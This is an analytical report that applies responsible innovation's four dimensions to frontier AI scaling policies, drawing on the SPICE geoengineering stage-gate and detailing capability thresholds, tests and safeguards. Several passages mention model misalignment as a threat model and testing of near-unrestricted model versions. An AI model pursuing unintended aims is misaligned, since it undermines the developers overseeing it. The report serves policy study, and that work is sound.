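# Responsible Innovation's Four Dimensions Applied to Frontier AI Scaling Policies

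## What responsible innovation and frontier scaling policies are

Responsible innovation is an approach to governing science and technology in which researchers, funders and companies examine the effects and aims of new work while they can still change it. Academics and research funders in the United Kingdom and the European Union developed it around 2010, mainly for publicly funded research. Its best-known version has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

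Frontier scaling policies are documents in which companies that build the most capable AI models state which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they will do once a model has them. The main examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. No published study seems to have assessed these policies against all four dimensions of responsible innovation, so a comparison has to start from the original texts.

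### The responsible innovation framework

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten wrote *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013) for the UK Research Councils, which publicly fund academic research in Britain, and for the scientists those councils support. They developed part of the framework alongside the paper's case study, an early research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. They also argue that the framework applies well beyond the councils, and anyone who wants to apply it to private companies relies on that argument.

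Stilgoe and colleagues define responsible innovation as "taking care of the future", which people do by acting together as stewards of the research and new technology of their own time. This responsibility is forward-looking, whereas courts and employers usually assign responsibility after someone has been harmed. Stilgoe and colleagues consider assigning it afterwards inadequate for new technologies, because nobody may have foreseen the harm and many people may each have contributed a small, blameless part. Stewardship is collective because a single scientist rarely controls what a field produces. The duty of care therefore extends to funders, universities, firms and regulators.

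The framework is based on questions that members of the public had raised. During the 2000s and early 2010s, British public bodies organised dialogues in which lay participants discussed emerging fields with scientists and policymakers. Macnaghten and Jason Chilvers analysed 17 of these dialogues to find concerns that recurred across technologies. Stilgoe and colleagues used the analysis to list questions that people want scientists to answer or to ask themselves, and grouped them under three headings.

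Product questions are about a technology's effects, including how its risks and benefits will fall across society and what other effects people can anticipate. Process questions are about how people run and oversee the work, for example who is in control and who will take responsibility if things go wrong. Purpose questions are about whether to do the work at all, why the researchers want to do it, and what the alternatives are.

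Existing institutions cover these headings unevenly. Regulators have long dealt with products, mostly by estimating risk, and research ethics committees supervise parts of the process, such as the consent of human subjects. No comparable institution oversees purposes, although purposes were prominent in the public's questions. In a 2010 dialogue on synthetic biology (the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms), participants asked what the research was for, why the scientists wanted to do it, what they stood to gain, what else it might do and how the scientists could know they were right.

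The four dimensions are meant to help an institution raise such questions and act on the answers. Anticipation is systematic "what if" thinking about plausible effects, including unintended ones. It should widen the range of futures that people prepare for, whereas prediction focuses their attention on one expected future. Its usual methods include scenario exercises and horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of change.

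Reflexivity means that an institution examines its own activities, commitments and assumptions, and recognises that other people may frame the problem differently. Scientists already criticise each other's methods within their profession, but Stilgoe and colleagues want this scrutiny to happen in public and to also cover the value judgements behind the research.

Inclusion brings stakeholders and members of the public into deliberation, for instance through citizens' juries and focus groups. Participants should be able to dispute how experts have framed an issue, not just choose between options the experts have prepared. Critics of public engagement have long warned that organisers can use it to win approval for decisions they have already made.

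Responsiveness is the capacity to change direction in light of new knowledge and public values. An institution might impose a moratorium or set up a stage-gate, a decision point at which a project must meet stated criteria to continue. The other dimensions depend on responsiveness for their effect, because a laboratory could hold excellent scenario workshops and public meetings without changing its plans.

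Synthetic biology is less closely connected with the framework than geoengineering is. The 2013 paper's only case study is the geoengineering project, but some of the questions behind the framework came from public dialogues on synthetic biology. The field later became one of the first in which British funders put responsible innovation into practice. A 2012 national roadmap for synthetic biology recommended it, and research centres in the field later built it into their programmes.

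Research funders adopted the idea quickly. In 2013 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a shortened version for the scientists it funds: anticipate, reflect, engage, act. The verbs correspond to the four dimensions, with "engage" standing for inclusion and "act" for responsiveness. Under "reflect", the council still asks researchers to consider the purposes of their work and their motives for it, as well as its implications. At European level the idea is called "responsible research and innovation". The European Commission announced in 2011 that it would reorganise its research policy around that concept, according to REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research.

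### How a frontier scaling policy works

A scaling policy centres on a conditional commitment that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. "Scaling" means training models with more and more computing power and data, which tends to produce new abilities that developers cannot fully forecast. Because the commitment is conditional, a company can keep scaling without predicting when dangerous abilities will appear. The company commits to looking for them and to having stronger protections ready when it finds them.

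METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the broadest comparison of these documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, so it is informed but hardly detached. In the typical policy the comparison describes, company staff begin with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe. For instance, a person with little training might use a model's advice to make a biological weapon. They then derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that path would become possible.

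The company then evaluates its models against the threshold, typically before release and often also during training and after release. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless. When a model approaches or crosses the threshold, the company applies two main kinds of safeguards. It secures the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy to run the model without restriction, and it limits and monitors how people use the model. If the safeguards are not ready, many of the policies require the company to delay release, and some also require it to stop development.

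The biological thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which METR reproduces, show how specific a condition can be. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so that later AI models do not raise the baseline. At this level OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. At this level the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

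Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar structure with different names. Its "Critical Capability Levels" are the minimal sets of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main paths the company can foresee. "Early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to these levels, and alert thresholds flag models that might reach one before the next full assessment. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for harms it considers significant but less than severe.

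Under the framework, Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the model reaches none of the levels, because it should then lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question. The protection a threshold system offers therefore depends heavily on which thresholds it includes and on whether the tests detect when a model has reached them.

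The conditional form is common but not universal. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds. The policies from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not, and Cohere's and NVIDIA's emphasized domain-specific risks. All twelve policies included safeguards for deployed models, and eleven included security for model weights. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing. The most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

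Anthropic, whose policy was the early model for this form, has since loosened it. Under version 2.2, in force until February 2026, crossing a threshold triggered "Required Safeguards" meant to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a table listing capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do by itself, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide recommendations. It reasons that a developer that paused alone might only hand the lead to less careful competitors.

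The rows differ in how much of the original "if X, then Y" they keep. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve a specific set of protections, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. For models that could automate AI research, it promises security research projects, published reports and extensive logging of its own development work, but it does not guarantee a resulting level of safety.

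The rewrite also added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic explicitly says are not hard commitments, though it will grade its own progress against them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the risks of its models and explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify them. Under version 3.4, Anthropic therefore publishes more of its reasoning than it did under version 2.2 but makes fewer fixed commitments.

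### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind became the third frontier AI company to adopt such a policy when it published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review of the company's latest revision.

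Governments then helped turn an experiment by three companies into an industry norm. At the AI Seoul Summit, later in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement to publish such policies. They agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined afterwards.

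By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy. Six had not, according to METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework limited to AI that runs on its devices. The best-known Western developers kept the Seoul promise and several others did not, which is about what one would expect from a voluntary pledge with no penalty. California has since made publication a legal requirement for large frontier developers.

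The companies revise their policies often, so any comparison has to specify a version. These are the newest published versions of the three main policies:

| Developer | Policy | First version | Version in force | Date of that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 (trial version) | 2 (rewrite under way) | 15 April 2025 |
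| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |

Anthropic has revised its policy most often, with nine numbered versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. The revisions vary greatly in importance. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, while 3.1 mainly clarified the definition of one threshold. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, new powers over external review. METR's index, *Published company policies*, still had 3.4 as the newest version in mid-November 2026. Google DeepMind's own list of versions ended at 3.1 as of late July.

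OpenAI's entry needs more caution, because the Preparedness Framework in force no longer describes everything the company does. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after an upcoming model, Astra, came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that the model had met the threshold, still using the existing framework. At the end of September, the company was developing a framework to codify its practices for the safety documentation that should precede large training runs (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). OpenAI has not published a version 3 of the Preparedness Framework.

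In May 2026, OpenAI published a similarly named Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the older document is the right one to compare with the four dimensions.

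### Why compare them

Responsible innovation is a framework for publicly funded science and frontier scaling policies are corporate safety documents, but both face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 and that Stilgoe and colleagues take up. Early in the life of a technology, people can change its course easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested, users have come to depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. Regulators who wait for evidence of harm will often get it too late to act.

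Both responsible innovation and scaling policies are attempts to act before that evidence arrives. The companies use some of the vocabulary of responsible innovation. Google DeepMind describes its protocols as its current understanding of how severe risks "may be anticipated and addressed", and Anthropic describes its policy as a matter of "anticipating and securing against emerging threats". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Google DeepMind may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level. Both companies expect to revise their documents as they learn.

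The two approaches differ in how they respond to the uncertainty. Stilgoe and colleagues would have an institution open its work to a wider group of people early on and let them question the aims of the research as well as its risks. The AI companies rely mostly on measurement. They choose a set of dangerous abilities, test for them, and tie their precautions to the results. These thresholds have a real advantage over the older framework's instructions to "reflect" or "engage", because they can specify when a company should act. They can also give warning before anyone has been hurt, since they are based on what a model can do rather than on past accidents. But the companies decide which abilities to test for and how much risk is acceptable, and participants in the British dialogues wanted to ask about choices of this kind.

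## How the framework worked on a geoengineering experiment, and the test drawn from it

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten tried out their framework on a geoengineering project that gave outsiders some influence over choices of this kind, though only after its public funders had committed the money. British university scientists ran the project, called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), from 2010 to 2013 to find out whether reflective particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. Three research councils funded it, with most of the money coming from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC).

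### The balloon and the stage-gate

Most of SPICE took place at desks and in laboratories. The exception, Cressey reported in *Canceled* in May 2012, was a plan to float a tethered balloon one kilometre up and pump about 150 litres of water through an attached hose. The water would have come out as a mist and evaporated before it reached the ground. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved so they could model a full-scale system at 20 kilometres.

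The universities' ethics committees approved the test on condition that it was safe and legal, according to *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013), an account by a social scientist and two members of the SPICE team. The test would spray only clean water, which threatened nobody, and no committee had the job of asking whether Britain should begin outdoor trials of a technology for altering the climate. *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023), a set of workshop slides, describes the test both as a balloon spraying water and as the UK's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. Both descriptions were accurate, but only the second gave people much reason to object.

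The funders were slow to recognise the second description. They had chosen SPICE at a "sandpit", a workshop in March 2010 where researchers devised projects together and competed for grants. For *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016) interviewed people who had been involved. The organisers had invited an environmental campaigner to be provocative at the start, and he raised ethics. But they selected only two social scientists, one of whom said it was unclear what the funders wanted them to do. Another participant recalled that the ethical discussion faded during the event and returned only at the end, once the organisers saw what they had chosen to fund. EPSRC then added a programme of public discussion groups and required the balloon test to pass a stage-gate.

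Richard Owen developed the criteria. Phil Macnaghten, a sociologist, chaired the five-member panel, which also included sociologist Brian Wynne; Duncan McLaren, who led Friends of the Earth Scotland until 2011; atmospheric scientist Gordon McFiggans; and aerospace engineer Guglielmo Aglietti. The panel interviewed the SPICE team on 15 June 2011 while Owen and EPSRC staff observed. The table lists each criterion with its result and the dimension that Macnaghten's slides attach to it.

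| Criterion | Dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks, which are acceptable | None given | Passed |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | None given | Passed |
| The team will explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders | Reflexivity | Pending |
| The team has described future applications and their effects, and has a way to review them as information emerges | Anticipation, responsiveness | Pending |
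| The team has a way to find out what the public and stakeholders think of those applications and effects | Inclusion | Pending |

The panel was satisfied on the two matters that regulators usually cover and wanted more on all three that the framework had added. This is good evidence that the framework raised questions that the ethics committees had passed over. It is weaker evidence that the team's answers were poor, because although the panel was independent of SPICE, advocates of the framework had written the questions and led the judging. Murphy and colleagues studied the case partly because everyone who had published a critical reflection on it had also taken part in it.

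### From "pass pending" to cancellation

The panel's overall verdict was "pass pending". One panel member told Murphy and colleagues that the panel and EPSRC had agreed that failing a single criterion would mean failing the whole test, which created some pressure to mark the weaker criteria as pending. This member took the verdict to mean that the team would pass if its further work proved adequate, but the scientists seemed to think that they had already passed and only had some paperwork left.

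Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, wrote on his blog the next day that the team had passed, pending some further effort. On 14 September 2011 two of the universities and one of the research councils announced that the test would probably take place within a few months. They cited the stage-gate as evidence that they were acting responsibly, although the panel had not yet seen the extra work it had asked for.

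By then *The Guardian* had published articles raising concerns about the balloon. On 26 September an international coalition of campaign groups wrote to Chris Huhne, the UK energy and climate secretary. Stelzer (2020) reports in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering* that more than 50 organisations signed a petition to cancel the project. EPSRC postponed the test that month so the team could consult more widely.

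The consultation consisted of 29 interviews, with campaigners, scientists and others, and a workshop for 15 people. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo report that participants largely agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk but still deserved more debate. One said, "The purpose was the problem." The organisers had looked for critical but constructive people, so the results show what informed critics thought but are weak evidence of public opinion at large. People who accepted the safety case still objected, so a better risk assessment would not have won them over.

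A patent application then made the purpose harder to defend. Before anyone had proposed SPICE, the consultant Peter Davidson and the Cambridge engineer Hugh Hunt had applied to patent equipment for carrying particles into the stratosphere by balloon. Davidson had advised at the sandpit, and Hunt was a SPICE investigator. Watson said the project team learned the details only a year into the project. Kirsty Kuo, another SPICE member, wrote in The Conversation that the funders had known of the potential conflict of interest before they awarded the £1.6 million grant. Nobody accused the applicants of acting improperly, and Hunt told Cressey that engineers routinely protect their inventions and that any revenue would go to climate charities.

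Participants in the 2010 dialogue on synthetic biology had wanted to know what scientists stood to gain from their research. None of the five criteria covered that question, so the panel could have approved everything submitted to it without learning about the patent.

In May 2012 the SPICE partners jointly called off the outdoor test and kept the rest of the project. Watson gave his own reasons in a statement that members of an online geoengineering group reposted in a thread begun by Carana (2012), *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*. No international agreement governed such research, and he felt that even a harmless demonstration was somewhat premature, though many colleagues disagreed. The patent application was a potentially significant conflict of interest. Consultation would also take time, and any further postponement would in practice have meant cancellation, because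 the test was meant to supply data for the project's own computer models and lost value with every month.

Others emphasised different reasons for the cancellation. Watson himself called the patent conflict a decisive factor, according to *A charter for geoengineering*, a follow-up article in *Nature*. Hunt told *Physics World* that the researchers had "had enough of waiting". The panel never met again and never rejected the experiment. The stage-gate probably mattered most because it helped cause a delay, which gave critics time to organise and left the team with a less useful experiment.

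### Limits and later criticism

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten admit that the framework was applied too late for the panel to question whether the project should exist. The grant had already been awarded, so the panel could only consider whether one experiment within it should go ahead. A panel member complained to Murphy and colleagues that he had expected to review a geoengineering project but ended up discussing whether a balloon would float. He could not tell whether the narrow scope reflected a lack of vision or deliberate manipulation, and he asked EPSRC for something more meaningful to review next time.

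The 2013 paper also concedes that a stage-gate can give an illusion of control, because those running it can stop one project while similar work continues elsewhere under another name. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo give the example of E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation conducted at about the same time as SPICE. It was clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers did not label it geoengineering, and it attracted less attention than SPICE. When governance depends on a project's stated purpose, it is hardest on researchers who are open about that purpose.

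The people closest to the case have mostly defended it. Watson described the stage-gate as exhausting but fair and rigorous, and he and his co-authors later judged the whole process worthwhile. Someone who was present said another scientist was frustrated at having to answer questions he did not consider part of his job. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe 2015) argues that a field experiment can be a place to contest the politics of a technology even when its physical risks are small. It compares SPICE with French trials of genetically modified crops, thousands of which attracted no wider interest in the decade up to 1996 before the trials became the focus of a fight over the future of farming. In 2023 Macnaghten concluded from the case that timing is critical, and added that the language of thresholds and physical risk can be misleading.

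Some engineers thought the team should have gone ahead. Stephen Salter of the University of Edinburgh argued in Carana's thread that a patent does not prevent research, that the application covered solid particles while SPICE would have used a liquid, and that the team could have learned a good deal by pumping water up the hose without releasing it. These points address the legal worry about the patent, but not the concerns of people who objected to the direction of the research or distrusted scientists with a possible stake in it.

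Stelzer objects more broadly. He treats SPICE as a failure and argues that wide participation can set back both research and the assessment of its options, because stakeholders may disagree about what the problem is and powerful groups can dominate the discussion. He would rather have experts carry out the ethical analysis and give decision-makers clear recommendations. He also claims that the increased participation led to the petition, but the timing is evidence against this. The campaigners' letter followed within weeks of the press coverage and the team's announcement, whereas the interviews and workshop took place while the test was on hold.

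His worry about unequal power is harder to dismiss, and it applies to any consultation a wealthy company might run. But the main disagreement is over what experts can settle. In *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*, Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013) accept that experts may be able to specify the range of new risks but hold that only society can judge whether those risks are acceptable. SPICE partly supports them, since the argument continued even though experts agreed the test was safe. But it does not show that a public process would have reached a better decision, because nobody knows what the cancelled test would have led to.

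### A stage-gate compared with a capability threshold

A stage-gate and a capability threshold are both conditions that people set before they know the outcome, but they differ in who controls them and what can trigger them.

| | SPICE stage-gate | Capability threshold in a typical scaling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | An academic working with the public funder | The company that builds the model |
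| Who judges | Five people from outside the project, including an environmental campaigner | Company staff and leaders, sometimes with outside testers or reviewers |
| What evidence counts | Safety and legal compliance, interviews with the scientists, descriptions of future uses, plans for consultation | Mainly tests of what the model can do, and of how well the safeguards work |
| What happens on failure | The experiment waits until the panel is satisfied | The company must add safeguards; many policies delay release until they are ready, and some halt development |

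The burden of proof also differs. It lay with the SPICE scientists, who could not launch their balloon until they had satisfied the panel. Under a threshold policy, a company carries on unless its tests show that a model is dangerous or getting close. Once a model crosses the threshold, the burden shifts to the company, which must show that its safeguards are adequate. A concern that no threshold covers may never cause a pause.

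Thresholds have some clear advantages. OpenAI's definition of meaningful help to a novice is open to interpretation, but much less so than the SPICE criterion that the team should have a way to understand public views. Companies also repeat their tests on successive models, whereas the SPICE panel met once. And while a geoengineering researcher might avoid scrutiny by giving a project a blander name, a developer cannot avoid a capability test that way.

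Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo reject thresholds as a way to decide which geoengineering research needs public scrutiny. Other scientists had proposed letting experiments proceed freely if their environmental effects were small enough. Stilgoe and his co-authors reply that scientifically defined thresholds "will not in themselves command public credibility", because people will disagree about where to draw the line and will care about what lies beyond it. This criticism applies only partly to AI. A company could use a capability threshold to decide when to strengthen its safeguards and still let outsiders question everything else. The criticism would apply in full to a company that treated a result below the threshold as a reason to end the discussion.

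The two devices differ less in how they treat purpose than they first appear to. The SPICE criteria required the team to explain its purpose clearly, but they gave the panel no grounds to reject a purpose that was clearly explained. It would be unfair to hold AI companies to a standard that SPICE, the framework's own showcase, did not meet, and the test below takes this into account.

### The test for scaling policies

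The 2013 paper lists questions but gives no pass marks. This report's author chose the questions below, assigned them to the four dimensions and set the cut-offs between levels. Another reader could reasonably make different choices.

Anticipation involves three questions: what other effects can people foresee, what is still unknown or may never be known, and how will the risks and benefits be distributed across society? A developer that studies one kind of disaster in great detail may still answer the third question poorly.

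The questions for reflexivity are why the researchers are doing the work, what the alternatives are, and how they know they are right. The first two are about purpose and the third is about method. A technical organisation will usually find the third easiest to answer in public.

For inclusion, the questions are who is taking part, who is in control, and how people should define and measure the risks and benefits. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten also borrow three criteria for judging a public dialogue from the French sociologist Michel Callon and his co-authors. Intensity is how early the organisers bring in members of the public and how carefully they decide the make-up of the group. Openness is how diverse the group is and whom it represents. Quality is how serious the discussion is and whether it continues over time. A company that held long, serious discussions with a few specialists could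 score well on quality but badly on openness.

The questions about responsiveness are how people should set and apply standards, and who will take responsibility if things go wrong. The 2013 paper draws on the Italian sociologist Luigi Pellizzoni to distinguish two senses of "respond", to react and to answer. An institution reacts when it changes what it does because of new knowledge or circumstances. It answers when it accounts for its conduct to people who question it and considers their values. A company that delays a model after a bad test result but never explains itself to anyone outside has reacted without answering.

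| Dimension | Met | Partly met | Neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | The company examines a range of plausible futures, including unintended social effects and who bears them, and updates the work | It looks ahead systematically, but only at a narrow class of harms | It waits for harm to appear, or plans for a single expected future |
| Reflexivity | It examines its aims, interests and alternatives in public, as well as its methods, and replies to rival views | It publicly questions its methods or assumptions but takes its purpose as given | It presents both its methods and its purpose as settled |
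| Inclusion | It does well on intensity, openness and quality, and participants can dispute how it has framed the problem | Outsiders have a real part, but the company falls short on at least one of the three criteria | Outsiders have no part, or only hear about decisions afterwards |
| Responsiveness | It both reacts and answers, and outside values as well as test results can change its course | It does one of these reliably, or both only on technical matters | It revises its documents without changing what it does, or does neither |

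Throughout, a written promise that a company has not yet acted on counts as partly met at most, because the SPICE announcement of September 2011 showed how easily an institution can cite a procedure as proof of responsibility before completing it. A low mark means that a policy leaves out something the framework requires, not that it fails to prevent catastrophes, which is what it was written to do.

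SPICE itself would not fully meet all four standards. By May 2012 the team and its funders had met the one for responsiveness. They had postponed and then cancelled the test, partly because of other people's objections, and Watson had explained the decision in public. The project partly met the standard for inclusion, since the interviews were serious and the participants varied, but nobody had consulted them before the funders chose the project. It had also only partly met the standard for anticipation in June 2011, when the panel wanted a fuller account of future uses and effects. Reflexivity is the hardest to score, because members of the team came to question the purpose of the test openly, but it took a stage-gate, a petition and a patent dispute to make them do so.

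## Anticipation: which futures the policies prepare for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all start with threat models, then move to thresholds, tests and safeguards. This approach is systematic, and much of it is more specific than anything the SPICE panel demanded. But the choice of threat models limits the later steps, because the companies don't test for futures that no threat model describes.

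### From a threat model to a safeguard

Google DeepMind uses internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside research to identify potentially severe harms, then traces the main foreseeable routes to each. It has settled on four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and automated AI research together with misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can identify a causal path from a model's abilities to a severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves each threat model. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to explain how the company decided which catastrophic risks to assess.

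The next step is to turn a threat model into a threshold, where small changes in wording can matter a lot. Until May 2026, a model reached Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make and use weapons that could cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

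Under the current wording, a model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic defines most of these terms. The weapons could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The model would enable a well-resourced team, with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes, to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to do this.

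The new version is easier to apply because testers know which kind of person the model would have to replace. It covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, whereas the earlier version covered only far worse ones. However, significant help from the model no longer counts if the team would still need the specialist. Anthropic explained only that the revision would better track the threat it was concerned about.

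OpenAI has the most concrete thresholds for cyberattacks of the three companies. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by running whole attacks automatically against targets with reasonable defences or by automatically finding and exploiting security flaws that would be useful in a real attack. A model reaches the Critical level if, with suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

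A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Testers have to estimate that harm, which depends on how many attackers there are and how well everyone else defends themselves, whereas OpenAI's threshold describes tasks that testers can set for a model. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

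OpenAI's wording is more concrete, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, still expresses moderate worry about the thresholds and particular worry about the cyber ones. The post points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI sets the cyber threshold too high, it may therefore be late in protecting against both cyber threats and misalignment.

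OpenAI describes its general testing method, so the post's further complaint that the framework contains almost nothing about the actual tests is a little harsh. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. If the results are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to its release. They also check whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online.

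OpenAI's testers approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model by using a version that almost never refuses a request, along with the best supporting software available. The company still treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. The group considers the scores but does not base its judgement on them alone. As the post notes, the specific tests and pass marks are in the documents that OpenAI publishes with each model, so a reader of the framework cannot tell how demanding the tests are.

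A company also has to decide how much warning it needs. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release and reassesses later versions that are meaningfully more capable. Its alert thresholds are supposed to leave a buffer between assessments. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind analyses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far from that level, the plan may simply move the alert threshold. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but Google DeepMind makes that judgment about its own model.

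Anthropic has gradually stopped specifying the details of its safety testing in advance. In October 2024 it replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold, and it dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing method. Anthropic reasoned that predefined tests might miss emerging risks and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. With these changes Anthropic acknowledges what nobody knows yet, but it also gives outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold it to before a model exists.

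All three companies allow work on safeguards to begin before a model reaches a threshold, and OpenAI starts this work once a model appears likely to cross one. In April 2025, however, OpenAI had not yet specified the most demanding safeguards, those for Critical models. It expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but in September 2026 it judged that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level under the same version of the framework.

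### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic worries that such acceleration could make all the other threats develop very quickly. In principle, the threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company evaluates only AI research, where it thinks its models are likely to be strong and progress is easier to assess.

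In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where one of its models could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous. When Anthropic revised the wording, it explained that the original could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. These differ because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

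The April revision settled on the first meaning and included a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

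For the doubled year, Anthropic gives only the 81-fold total. The arithmetic is more striking when applied to the part of the process that AI researchers can most directly speed up:

| One year of progress | Growth in computing power | Gain from better algorithms | Effective scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Doubled, with both parts speeding up equally | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |
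| Doubled, with computing power growing as before | 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold |

In the last row, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a year, as much as they normally improve in three. So if the supply of chips and electricity does not also grow faster, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress before Anthropic counted overall progress as doubled.

The April version gave two ways to reach the threshold. The first was for Anthropic's models to be able to fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which required the company to observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. It also had to be plausible that automation was largely responsible, in a way that could accelerate progress further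 if the trend continued.

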